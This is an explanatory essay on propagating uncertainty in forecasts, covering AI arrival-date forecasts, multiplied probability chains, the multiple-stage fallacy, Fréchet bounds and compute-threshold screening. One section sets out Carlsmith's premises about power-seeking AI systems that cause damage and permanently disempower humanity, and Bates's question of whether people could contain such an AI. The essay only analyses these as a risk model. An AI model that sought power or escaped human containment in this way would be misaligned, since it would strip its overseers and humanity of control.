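Uncertainty about how much AI helps today shifts the forecast arrival date by over two and a half years, far more than uncertainty about what time horizon would be sufficient. Better measurement of how much AI helps now could therefore narrow the forecast. Nobody can measure the sufficient time horizon until AI reaches it.

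The forecasters' overall distributions for the Automated Coder in August were:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends of the ranges are within five months of one another, while the late ends are 40 years apart. The dates apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of the actual date would also need to include the probability of a deliberate slowdown.

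Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. AI Futures Project acknowledged that the forecasters might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. The same person set the parameters for all three methods, so the methods' errors are probably correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates.

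Brendan Halstead used the earliest-of and latest-of structures to adjust the forecast for the next milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model leaves out automated chip production, which could shorten the wait, so Halstead drew a maximum delay of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, and kept the earlier of the model's date and the date set by that maximum. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, Halstead also set a minimum delay of six months in a quarter of the draws.

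The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model distribution had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November below 4%.

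Forecasters at the AI Futures Project responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate. The median date in those simulations for a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the dates were later, because this implied slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations. Simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. In their latest forecasts, all the forecasters expect this AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI matching top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028.

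Filtering simulations is a reasonable way to use new data, but it works poorly when the data fall far into the tail. The few surviving draws have unusual parameters, and they are informative only if the model's structure is right. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. The filter should also account for measurement error. If the true acceleration could be 1.3-fold, draws with that value should get some weight too, and these were much more common in the model and probably have later arrival dates.

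Critics accept that progress has accelerated but dispute what this implies about arrival dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and notes that small differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the evidence bears on only one stage. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could match experts there, and METR's report contains no evidence about how long that would take. Tadepalli also suggests that much of the acceleration may come from more compute for experiments rather than from automation.

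*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with data on AI use inside companies. At 80% success, the horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold shortfall is about five doublings, so it would delay arrival by only 20 to 23 months at the rates Lifland and Kokotajlo assumed in April. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. This matters more for the arrival date because slower growth lengthens every remaining doubling.

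## Chains of probabilities

Some forecasts give the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date. Analysts often calculate this probability by splitting the event into steps, estimating a probability for each step, and multiplying the estimates. Since the inputs are probabilities, it is less obvious what a range for one of them means, or whether adding ranges should change the answer.

### Civilisations in the galaxy

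The best-known argument for using distributions in such a chain concerns extraterrestrial life. The Fermi paradox is that other civilisations seem likely in a galaxy with so many stars, yet we see no sign of them. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the paradox arises because most people put a single number on each factor.

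Their toy model multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2.

- **Single numbers.** With every factor at 0.1, the chance is 1 in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars then has 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.
- **Distributions.** Drawing the nine factors at random gives the same average of 100, but the median is only about 9, and some draws give far less than 1. Averaged over all the draws, the chance of an empty galaxy is 21.45%.

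The two methods differ because all the stars in a draw share the same nine factors. If one factor is very low, civilisations are rare around every star in that draw. For a single star, both methods give a 1 in a billion chance of a civilisation.

For the real factors, Sandberg and colleagues mostly used log-uniform distributions, which make every order of magnitude between two limits equally likely:

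| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1–100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1–1 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1–1 |
| Share of those planets where life begins | see below |
| Share of those where intelligence develops | 0.001–1 |
| Share of those with a detectable civilisation | 0.01–1 |
| Years for which it stays detectable | 100–10 billion |

For the origin of life, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" draws a rate from a lognormal distribution with a median of one origin per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, then converts it to a share of planets with the formula 1 − e^(−rate). In about half the draws, life begins on most habitable planets, and in most of the others it begins almost nowhere.

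The simulation gave a mean of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32. It put the probability that humanity is alone at about 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Taking into account that we have detected no other civilisations raises the probability for the galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on how visible other civilisations would be.

Critics object mainly to the treatment of the origin of life. They see no clear justification for a spread of 50 orders of magnitude and argue that the equation's structure favours an empty galaxy. A share can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so widening its range mostly adds low values. A newly proposed way for life to begin could therefore widen the range and make life look rarer.

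One critic reran the model with a log-uniform range for the origin of life, based on published estimates. The chance that we are alone in the universe fell from 26% in the critic's own replication to 0.004%, but the chance that we are alone in the galaxy stayed near 50%. The critic's preferred values, which are more optimistic for several factors, lowered the chance for the galaxy to 6%. The claim about the universe depends almost entirely on the model's extreme distribution for the origin of life. The claim about the galaxy is less sensitive to that distribution, but it still depends on the ranges chosen.

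### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The most widely discussed chain of probabilities about AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The chain concerns AI systems that make strategic plans and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. Each premise refers to the period before 2070, and its probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

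| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
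| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The original premises had given a stacked range, from about 1% with all of them at their low ends to about 40% with all of them at their high ends. If the six premises contributed equally and independently, simulation would narrow this range to roughly 3% to 13%. Carlsmith found that sampling narrowed it only "a bit" and warned that sampling misses some correlations. Someone who expects the technical problem to be hard may also expect the attempts to contain it to fail, so the wider range could be the better description.

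*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's 2022 contest entry, applied Sandberg and colleagues' approach to a slightly altered version of Carlsmith's steps. Bates collected answers from 42 readers of online forums and ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked a random answer for every step, usually from different people, and multiplied the answers together. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher.

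Bates's headline estimate was a 1.6% risk of catastrophe. This figure is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), averaging the logarithms of those odds and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was about 9.6%.

For a bet on a single event, the ordinary mean is the right probability to use. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Across many such cases, the event happens 10% of the time, which is the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of odds is 4.6%, and anyone who sold insurance at that price would lose money. The sixfold gap between Bates's two figures comes from the choice of average, so it is not evidence that the risk is lower.

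The spread is still useful for deciding what to study. If the risk might be under 3% or over 50%, it is very important to find out which. Bates concluded that the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power.

### Five steps with a shared cause

The mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means, so adding spread to independent steps without changing their means doesn't change the probability of a one-off event. It does change the median and the chance of an extreme value. In the galaxy example, it also changed the chance of finding no civilisations, because billions of stars shared one unknown rate. An AI catastrophe by 2070 either happens or doesn't, so it is more like a civilisation arising around a single star.

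Correlation between the steps changes the answer. Suppose an event needs five steps, and an analyst thinks each step is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of succeeding. Stacking the worst cases gives 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and stacking the best cases gives 0.9⁵, or 59%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

| What decides between 10% and 90% | Draws below 0.1% | Draws at 59% | Chance that all five steps succeed |
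|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since each chance is exactly 50% | none | none | 3.1% |
| A separate unknown for each step | 50% | 3% | 3.1% |
| One unknown shared by all the steps | 50% | 50% | 29.5% |

The first two rows have the same answer despite very different spreads. In the last row, the correct answer is the average of 0.001% and 59%, which is almost ten times the product of the averages. The shared unknown might be how difficult a scientific problem turns out to be.

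An analyst can also get the correct answer without any distributions, by conditioning each step on the earlier ones:

1. The first step has a 50% chance.
2. If it succeeds, the 90% case becomes much more believable. Its probability rises from 50% to 90%.
3. The second step therefore has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.
4. By the same reasoning, the third step has a chance of 89%, and the fourth and fifth have about 90% each.
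5. Multiplying 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 × 0.90 gives about 30%.

A chain of single numbers is therefore sound if each number is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Someone who asks about each of the five steps separately will get an answer of 50% every time, and each answer will be correct for that step alone.

Bates's survey shows the same effect in real answers. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead of randomly mixing answers from different respondents, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to about 17.3%. People who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high ones for others, and the mixing erased that pattern. The comparison is inexact because some respondents skipped questions. Bates considered the difference between the two means tolerable for such an uncertain risk.

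The simulation should preserve the pattern if respondents disagree about a real common factor, such as the difficulty of controlling AI. The case for preserving it is weaker if some respondents are simply more pessimistic than others, though mixing their answers would not remove that pessimism.

### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a longer chain and arrived at a probability of 0.4%. They set a high bar, requiring AI to be able to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and to be deployed at scale by 2043.

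| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running AI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
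| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The third step contains its own propagated distribution. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and gave an 80% chance that AI would need a number within four orders of magnitude of that. They judged the hardware of 2023 to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and expected it to improve by no more than two. AI would therefore have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computation.

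A hand calculation gives about 17%, close to their 16%. If the logarithm of the requirement follows a bell curve, the 80% range implies a standard deviation of 4 ÷ 1.282, or 3.12 orders of magnitude. The chance that the requirement is at least three orders of magnitude below the middle of the distribution is then Φ(−3 ÷ 3.12), or about 17%. If the middle were a thousand times lower, the chance of falling below that same threshold would be 50%.

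Several of these assumptions now look dated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited self-driving cars as evidence that AI masters real tasks slowly, and doubted that AI would match the cost and quality of human drivers by 2043. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also put the combined probability of their first two steps at 24% by 2043. Even the most cautious of the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts puts the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 above 24%, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

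The cost estimate is also dated. In Epoch AI's data, the median rate of decline in the price of a given level of performance is 50-fold a year. At that rate, the price falls 100-fold in about 14 months, a drop that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected better hardware to produce in 15 years. Hardware alone can't explain such a fall, so the computation needed for a given task must also be shrinking. These prices are for benchmark questions, and the price of a full human-equivalent worker may not fall as fast.

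The physical and political steps are harder to judge, and they now determine most of the result. Raising the first two steps to 95% and the third to 80% increases the final probability from 0.4% to 7.5%. Even if all three were certain, the final probability would be only 10.4%, the product of the other seven probabilities.

However, an analyst who updates the first three steps also has to reconsider those seven numbers. All ten steps share a deadline, so the date when capable AI arrives affects the probability of each. If capable AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2040, companies have 13 years instead of three to build robots, chip factories and power plants, and they can use AI to help. A war or depression also has fewer years in which to interrupt the research beforehand.

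Conditioning can also lower the later probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that visible progress towards transformative AI would greatly increase the risk of war and of strict regulation, because rival states would feel threatened and workers would fear for their jobs. If they are right, an early arrival would help with the factories but make war and strict regulation harder to avoid.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

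Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has argued that people should altogether avoid estimating an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages, which he named the multiple-stage fallacy. The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, with at best a 50% chance of passing each. The product is about 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%.

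By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's chain implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump about 75%. According to Arbital, such estimates go wrong in three main ways:

- **The later probabilities are too low.** They should assume that every earlier step has succeeded. Even people who know this find it hard to imagine how much their views would change. In the five-step example above, four successes raise the chance of the fifth from 50% to 90%, but Silver's later stages stayed at 50%.
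- **The chain leaves out other routes.** An event may not need every listed step. Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that was supposed to be the sixth stage.
- **People avoid extreme probabilities.** If nobody is willing to say 95%, adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely. A sceptic may also be tempted to list more of them.

The third problem grows quickly with the length of the chain. In a chain of ten steps with the same probability, 58% per step gives 0.4% overall, 80% gives 11%, and 93% gives 48%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that their steps were generic enough to cover many routes and that they had conditioned each one.

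Silver's failure is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. But Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* quotes Silver's admission that "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake" and notes that he had not based his early dismissal of Trump on the numbers. The error may therefore have come as much from the judgement behind the chain as from multiplying the probabilities.

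Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the estimate did not make the errors Yudkowsky described. He said that its probabilities were conditional, as a footnote explained, and that the best alternative route had less than a 0.1% chance. He added that he had wanted cryonics to work and had planned to sign up if the result passed a threshold he chose beforehand.

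Kaufman accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising successes and that the first version of the estimate had so many categories for "other" failures that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. But businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who complete each stage of a purchase, which Kaufman considered much better than guessing the final share directly. Businesses can measure those shares, though, and nobody can measure the probability of each step in a chain of unprecedented events.

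The broader reply to Yudkowsky is that the multiplication is valid, because the probability that A and B both happen always equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. An objection to the number of steps alone would apply equally to careful and careless estimates. Carlsmith adds that a short argument can hide necessary steps. The earlier experiments with business students, in which calculated probabilities beat direct ones, also count against a general ban on multiplying probabilities. A critic should therefore identify the step with the wrong probability or the route that the analyst missed.

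### Checking a chain

Three checks address these errors, and an analyst can do them without a simulation.

1. **Condition each step on the earlier ones.** Before estimating the fourth step, write down what would probably explain the success of the first three. If one cause could explain them all, split the estimate into scenarios, such as "the problem is easy" and "the problem is hard". Multiply the steps within each scenario, then average the results, weighting each by the scenario's probability. This is how the five-step example gives 30% instead of 3%.

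2. **List the other routes.** Carlsmith's product covers only catastrophes that satisfy all six premises, so it is a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. Long lists of routes carry the opposite danger, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, which is too high if the routes tend to succeed or fail together.

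3. **Compare the product with a direct estimate.** The analyst should write down the direct estimate first, so that the product can't influence it. Regrouping the steps is a similar test. Carlsmith reduced the six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. The agreement with the original 5.1% is weak evidence, because Carlsmith had deliberately made the two versions consistent. If a six-step chain gives 1% and the direct estimate is 20%, the difference is the same as between steps of about 46% and steps of about 76%. The analyst can then go through the steps and ask whether 76% would be believable once the earlier ones had succeeded. If it would not be, the direct estimate is probably too high.

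## When only bounds can be defended

Every method described so far needs a distribution for each input and an assumption about how the inputs depend on one another. An analyst who has no evidence for these has to invent them. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, used ten short problems to argue that invented distributions can make a risk look smaller than the evidence allows, and that bounds are often the only answer an analyst can defend.

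### A range with no known shape

In Ferson's first problem, A lies between 0.2 and 0.4, B lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nobody knows anything else about them. Their product must lie between 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Ferson put the problem to a mailing list of risk analysts, and about two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave this range. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic method, usually a simulation with uniform distributions for A and B.

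That simulation has the same limits but adds a peak in the middle. It puts about 70% of the probability in the middle half of the range and only 1.3% in the top tenth. Nothing in the problem supports those numbers. A and B could always be at their upper limits, which would make the product 0.2 every time. If values in the top tenth were dangerous, the simulation would make the danger look rare without any evidence that it is.

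The usual defence of the uniform distribution, which goes back to Laplace, is that an analyst with no reason to favour any value should treat them all as equally likely. But the resulting probabilities depend on how the analyst expresses the quantity. Suppose AI time horizons double every 4 to 12 months. If all doubling times in that range are equally likely, the chance of one under 6 months is 25%. The same range is also one to three doublings a year, and if all of those rates are equally likely, the chance is 50%.

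If the distribution of even one input is unknown, a simulation can give a misleadingly precise probability. In Ferson's second problem, A lies between 0.2 and 0.3, but its distribution within that range is unknown. B has a known lognormal distribution with a median of 5 and a standard deviation about a fifth of its mean. A simulation that assumes A is uniformly distributed gives a 15% chance that A × B is below 1. The chance would be 50% if A were always 0.2, and about 2% if A were always 0.3.

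### Fréchet's inequalities

Analysts may also know each input's distribution but not how the inputs depend on one another. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet published limits for this situation in 1935. For any two events E and F,

- max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F))
- max(P(E), P(F)) ≤ P(E or F) ≤ min(1, P(E) + P(F))

Suppose event E has a 70% chance and event F a 60% chance. Their chances add up to 130%, so the events must overlap by at least 30%. They can't overlap by more than 60%, because that is all of F. The chance of both is therefore between 30% and 60%, and it is 42% if the events are independent. The chance of at least one is between 70% and 100%.

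In the five-step chain from the previous section, each step had a 50% chance of success by itself. Fréchet's limits on the chance that all five succeed are 0% and 50%. Both earlier answers, 3% with separate unknowns and 30% with a shared one, lie within these limits.

Ferson's third problem applies the same idea to a product. A is lognormal with a median of 2, and B is lognormal with a median of 5. Their standard deviations are about 10% and 20% of their means, respectively. The task is to find how often the product of A and B exceeds 14.

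| Link between A and B | Chance that the product exceeds 14 |
|---|---|
| A is high exactly when B is low | 0.03% |
| Independent | 6.5% |
| A and B always rise and fall together | 13% |
| Unknown | 0% to 25% |

An analyst who tries every correlation from −1 to 1 in an ordinary simulation will never get a probability above 13%. Perfect correlation pairs the highest A with the highest B, which takes the product much further past 14 than it needs to go. The worst arrangement, which a correlation coefficient can't represent, pairs the highest values of A with only fairly high values of B, and vice versa, so that as many products as possible just exceed 14.

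For the same reason, measuring the correlation does not determine the risk. At a correlation of 0.3, simulation software would give a risk of about 9%, but many different patterns of dependence have that correlation, and some of them give a higher risk. When Ferson wrote, nobody knew how to calculate the best possible bounds for a known correlation.

### Did a training run exceed 10²⁵ FLOP?

The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP creates a question of this kind whenever a developer keeps its training details private. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold, but for models without reported details it had to estimate compute from benchmark performance. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives developers this formula:

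training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

In its examples, the European Commission rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, half the 8-bit rating that defines an H100e. At that speed, a run exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ operations if its chip-hours multiplied by its utilisation come to more than 2.81 million.

Suppose an outsider's 90% intervals are 5 to 12 million for a training run's H100-hours and 30% to 50% for its utilisation. If both quantities are lognormal, their medians are 7.75 million hours and 38.7%, which multiply to 3.0 million H100-hours at full utilisation. If the two quantities are also independent, the chance that the run exceeded the threshold is 58%.

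Independence is hard to defend here. Larger runs may be harder to keep busy, or the most skilled teams may have both the largest runs and the highest utilisation. Fréchet's inequalities give limits that hold either way:

1. **Lower limit.** The run must have passed if it used more than 8.6 million chip-hours and its utilisation was above 32.7%, because those two numbers multiply to 2.81 million. The chances are 35% and 86%, so the chance of both is at least 35 + 86 − 100 = 21%.
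2. **Upper limit.** The run can have passed only if it used more than 5.7 million chip-hours or its utilisation was above 49.2%. The chances are 88% and 6%, so the chance of at least one is no more than 94%.

Other dividing points give wider limits. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, describe how to build such bounds from whatever an analyst does know, such as the limits of an input, its median, or a range for the parameters of a lognormal. Applied to this run, different states of knowledge give very different bounds:

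| What the analyst is willing to assume | Chance that the run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Both lognormals, independent | 58% |
| The same, but the median could be anywhere from 7 to 8.6 million chip-hours | 45%–71% |
| Both lognormals, any dependence | 21%–94% |
| Only hard limits and medians, independent | 25%–100% |
| Only hard limits | 0%–100% |

In the fourth row, there is a 25% chance that both inputs are above their medians, and every such run passes. All the other runs could pass too. In the last row, training compute lies between 5.3 × 10²⁴ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the stacked range. Ferson and colleagues point out that worst-case arithmetic is the special case of probability bounds in which the analyst knows only the limits. A stacked range is therefore correct when the limits are all the analyst knows, but it is a poor answer when the analyst knows more and leaves it out.

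The bounds also have weaknesses. As Ferson and colleagues acknowledge, their method lets users assume that the inputs are independent or assume nothing about their dependence, but it can't use partial knowledge of a correlation. If a quantity appears twice in the formula, as the cloud share does in the DeepMind estimate, the bounds can be wider than necessary. They also hold only if the formula is right and the bounds on the inputs contain the true values.

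### Why a forecast can still use a distribution

Ferson's argument explicitly depends on treating probabilities as frequencies. That suits a polluted site with thousands of residents, where the share of people whose dose exceeds a limit is a fact, and a distribution with an invented peak can get it wrong. A single training run, by contrast, either exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP or didn't, so a probability can only express how strongly someone should believe that it did.

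Ferson accepted that most probability theorists take this second view, and conceded that a uniform distribution "may be reasonable" for "a single underlying number". Ferson and colleagues also granted that the maximum entropy criterion, a standard rule for choosing the least informative distribution, is the best way to represent ignorance in one distribution, but they objected that no single distribution can represent it fully.

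The concession covers most estimates in AI forecasting, since quantities such as DeepMind's computing capacity on a given day, the cost of a particular run and the arrival date of a capability are all single numbers. But the concession does not establish that any particular distribution shape is right, as the doubling-time example shows, and it gives no reason to assume independence.

Ferson still objected to putting an analyst's beliefs into a public agency's risk assessment, because the result would be "a formal calculation of suspicions". This objection is serious when the agency presents the result as science, but weaker when the alternative is a decision based on suspicions that nobody has written down.

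Suppose auditing the training run costs $1 million and missing a run above the threshold would cost $2 million. The audit is worthwhile if the chance that the run exceeded the threshold is more than 50%. With bounds of 21% and 94%, the chance could be above or below 50%, but the regulator must still decide whether to audit. An official who orders the audit is acting as if the chance were above 50%, and critics can't examine a probability that the official never stated.

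The same bounds would be enough if a missed run cost $10 million. The audit would then be worthwhile at any probability above 10%, and the lower bound is higher than that. Bounds are enough to make a decision whenever the break-even probability lies outside them. An analyst can check this before trying to defend a distribution.

Some theorists instead extend probability to allow for gaps in knowledge. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies one such theory, imprecise probability, to AI rules. The theory replaces the single distribution with a credal set, a closed and convex set of distributions, and the single fair price of a bet with two prices. Someone with bounds of 21% and 94% would pay up to 21 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the run exceeded the threshold, and would sell one for 94 cents or more. Between those prices, they would not trade. A regulator can't abstain in the same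 way, because leaving the run unaudited is also a decision.

A report can state the bounds that the evidence supports, then add a distribution and label it as judgement. Ferson considered subjective estimates "perfectly reasonable" in a secondary what-if analysis, as long as readers could tell them apart from the evidence.

### When a stack is the right tool

A stack of worst cases is useful when the question is whether a quantity could exceed a limit. If even the most cautious calculation stays below the limit, the analyst needs no distribution. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001) builds this idea into three tiers:

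| Tier | Calculation | What the site manager compares with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One figure, mostly from cautious inputs | The figure itself |
| 2 | Monte Carlo simulation of how risk varies between people | A high percentile of the risk, usually between the 90th and 99.9th |
| 3 | Simulation that keeps variability and uncertainty separate | A high percentile with confidence limits around it |

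The manager can stop at any tier. For cancer, the programme's range of concern runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. If the first-tier figure is clearly below that range and confidence in it is high, the manager can decide to take no further action. A figure clearly above the range can justify a cleanup if confidence in it is also high. If the figure falls within the range and confidence is low, the manager collects more data or moves to the second tier. EPA adds that it may be appropriate to give the simple calculation more weight when the simulation is very uncertain.

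Passing a cautious screen is much stronger evidence than failing one. The earlier stack of five inputs overshot the 95th percentile about 21-fold, so a stacked figure ten times the limit could correspond to a 95th percentile of only about half the limit. The criticism of Superfund's stacked figures is therefore weak when applied to a screen used only to decide which sites need a closer look.

Training compute suits the same treatment. One of the European Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours, or about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 50% utilisation. A cautious analyst can set utilisation at 100%, which no real run achieves, and use the chip's faster 8-bit rating:

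370,000 × 3,600 × 1,979 trillion × 1 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a quarter of the threshold, so the model is below it whatever the true utilisation was. By the same calculation, any run of less than 1.4 million H100-hours is also below the threshold. If utilisation was at least 10%, a run of more than 28 million H100-hours must have exceeded the threshold, even at the slower 16-bit rating. Only runs between those two sizes need a closer estimate.

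The screen works only if the calculation includes everything that counts. The European Commission's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data as well as the main training run, but a published chip-hour figure may cover only the main run. For the model with 370,000 chip-hours, the omitted work would change the answer only if it used almost three times as much compute as the cautious figure. A model calculated to be at 90% of the threshold would have much less room for omissions.

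The official guidance also contains a bound with no probability attached. Developers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Even with the largest permitted error, a reported figure below 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is under the threshold and one above 1.43 × 10²⁵ is over it. For a reported figure between the two, the true value could be on either side of the threshold, and the guidance doesn't give the probability of an error of a given size.

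### Upper and lower bounds on AI risk

Estimates of harm from AI rely on weaker evidence than estimates of compute, and researchers have begun to ask which kind of bound they can support. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and reported that most current models assume independent inputs, which they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. Modelling every correlation is hard because ten inputs form 45 pairs, and nobody has measured the correlations between them.

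Jackson and colleagues suggest matching the bound to the decision. Enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound, while a lower bound or a rough direction may be enough to decide which safeguard to build first. Two models can give different estimates of the yearly damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order.

Many current methods give only lower bounds because they add up the risk from selected scenarios and leave out the rest. Setting every input in the selected scenarios to its worst case does not account for the missing ones. If an analyst shows that each of three kinds of attack has at most a 2% chance, Fréchet's second inequality limits the chance that at least one occurs to 6%, but that limit doesn't cover a fourth kind. The compute screen avoids this problem because its formula has few factors and the analyst can check that none is missing.

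*Dark Speculation* (2025) treats the missing scenarios as the central problem and proposes almost the opposite of Ferson's remedy. One group would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would then assign probabilities and costs to them. Underwriters are used to setting prices on thin evidence, so they would produce the numbers a decision needs. Those numbers would still be judgements, so readers would also need the underwriters' reasons.

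Jackson and colleagues also favour combining several models, as weather forecasters do, weighting each model by its past accuracy. Ferson reported a long-standing objection that averaging mutually exclusive theories makes no sense. When forecasting a single event, however, averaging the probabilities is legitimate if the weights express how believable each theory is. Weather forecasters can derive their weights from thousands of past forecasts, but models of AI catastrophe have no such record, so their weights would again be a matter of judgement. Reporting the highest and lowest results alongside the average would show how much the forecast depends on those weights.

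Even when people agree on the bounds, someone has to choose which one to use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a regulator can use the upper bound on a harm's probability to deliberately overestimate the risk, or the lower bound to avoid unnecessary rules. The choice depends on whether overestimating or underestimating the risk would be worse, which can't be determined by collecting more data on the harm.

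How the event is defined can matter even more than which end of the range is used. According to the same analysis, a harm may be improbable in one interaction but probable over a year of use. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a 1 in a million chance of causing a serious harm, and people have 100,000 conversations with it a year. By Fréchet's second inequality, the yearly chance of at least one harm is between 1 in a million and 10%. If the conversations are independent, the chance is 9.5%, close to the upper limit. The lower limit applies only if a harm in any one conversation would mean a harm in all of them. A developer can therefore defend 10% as an upper limit without knowing how the failures depend on one another, provided that the figure for a single conversation is sound.

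## Testing whether the intervals are wide enough

A simulation doesn't check whether its input intervals are wide enough, so overconfident inputs produce an overconfident result. The direct test is to collect past intervals and count how many contained the value later observed.

### Old measurements and old forecasts

In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994), Shlyakhter made this comparison for physics, population and energy. For physics, he paired the earliest measurement of each quantity with the latest. He had 79 pairs for the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetism of atomic nuclei and 76 for the scattering of neutrons. In every pair, the new measurement was at least four times as precise as the old one, so it could stand in for the true value.

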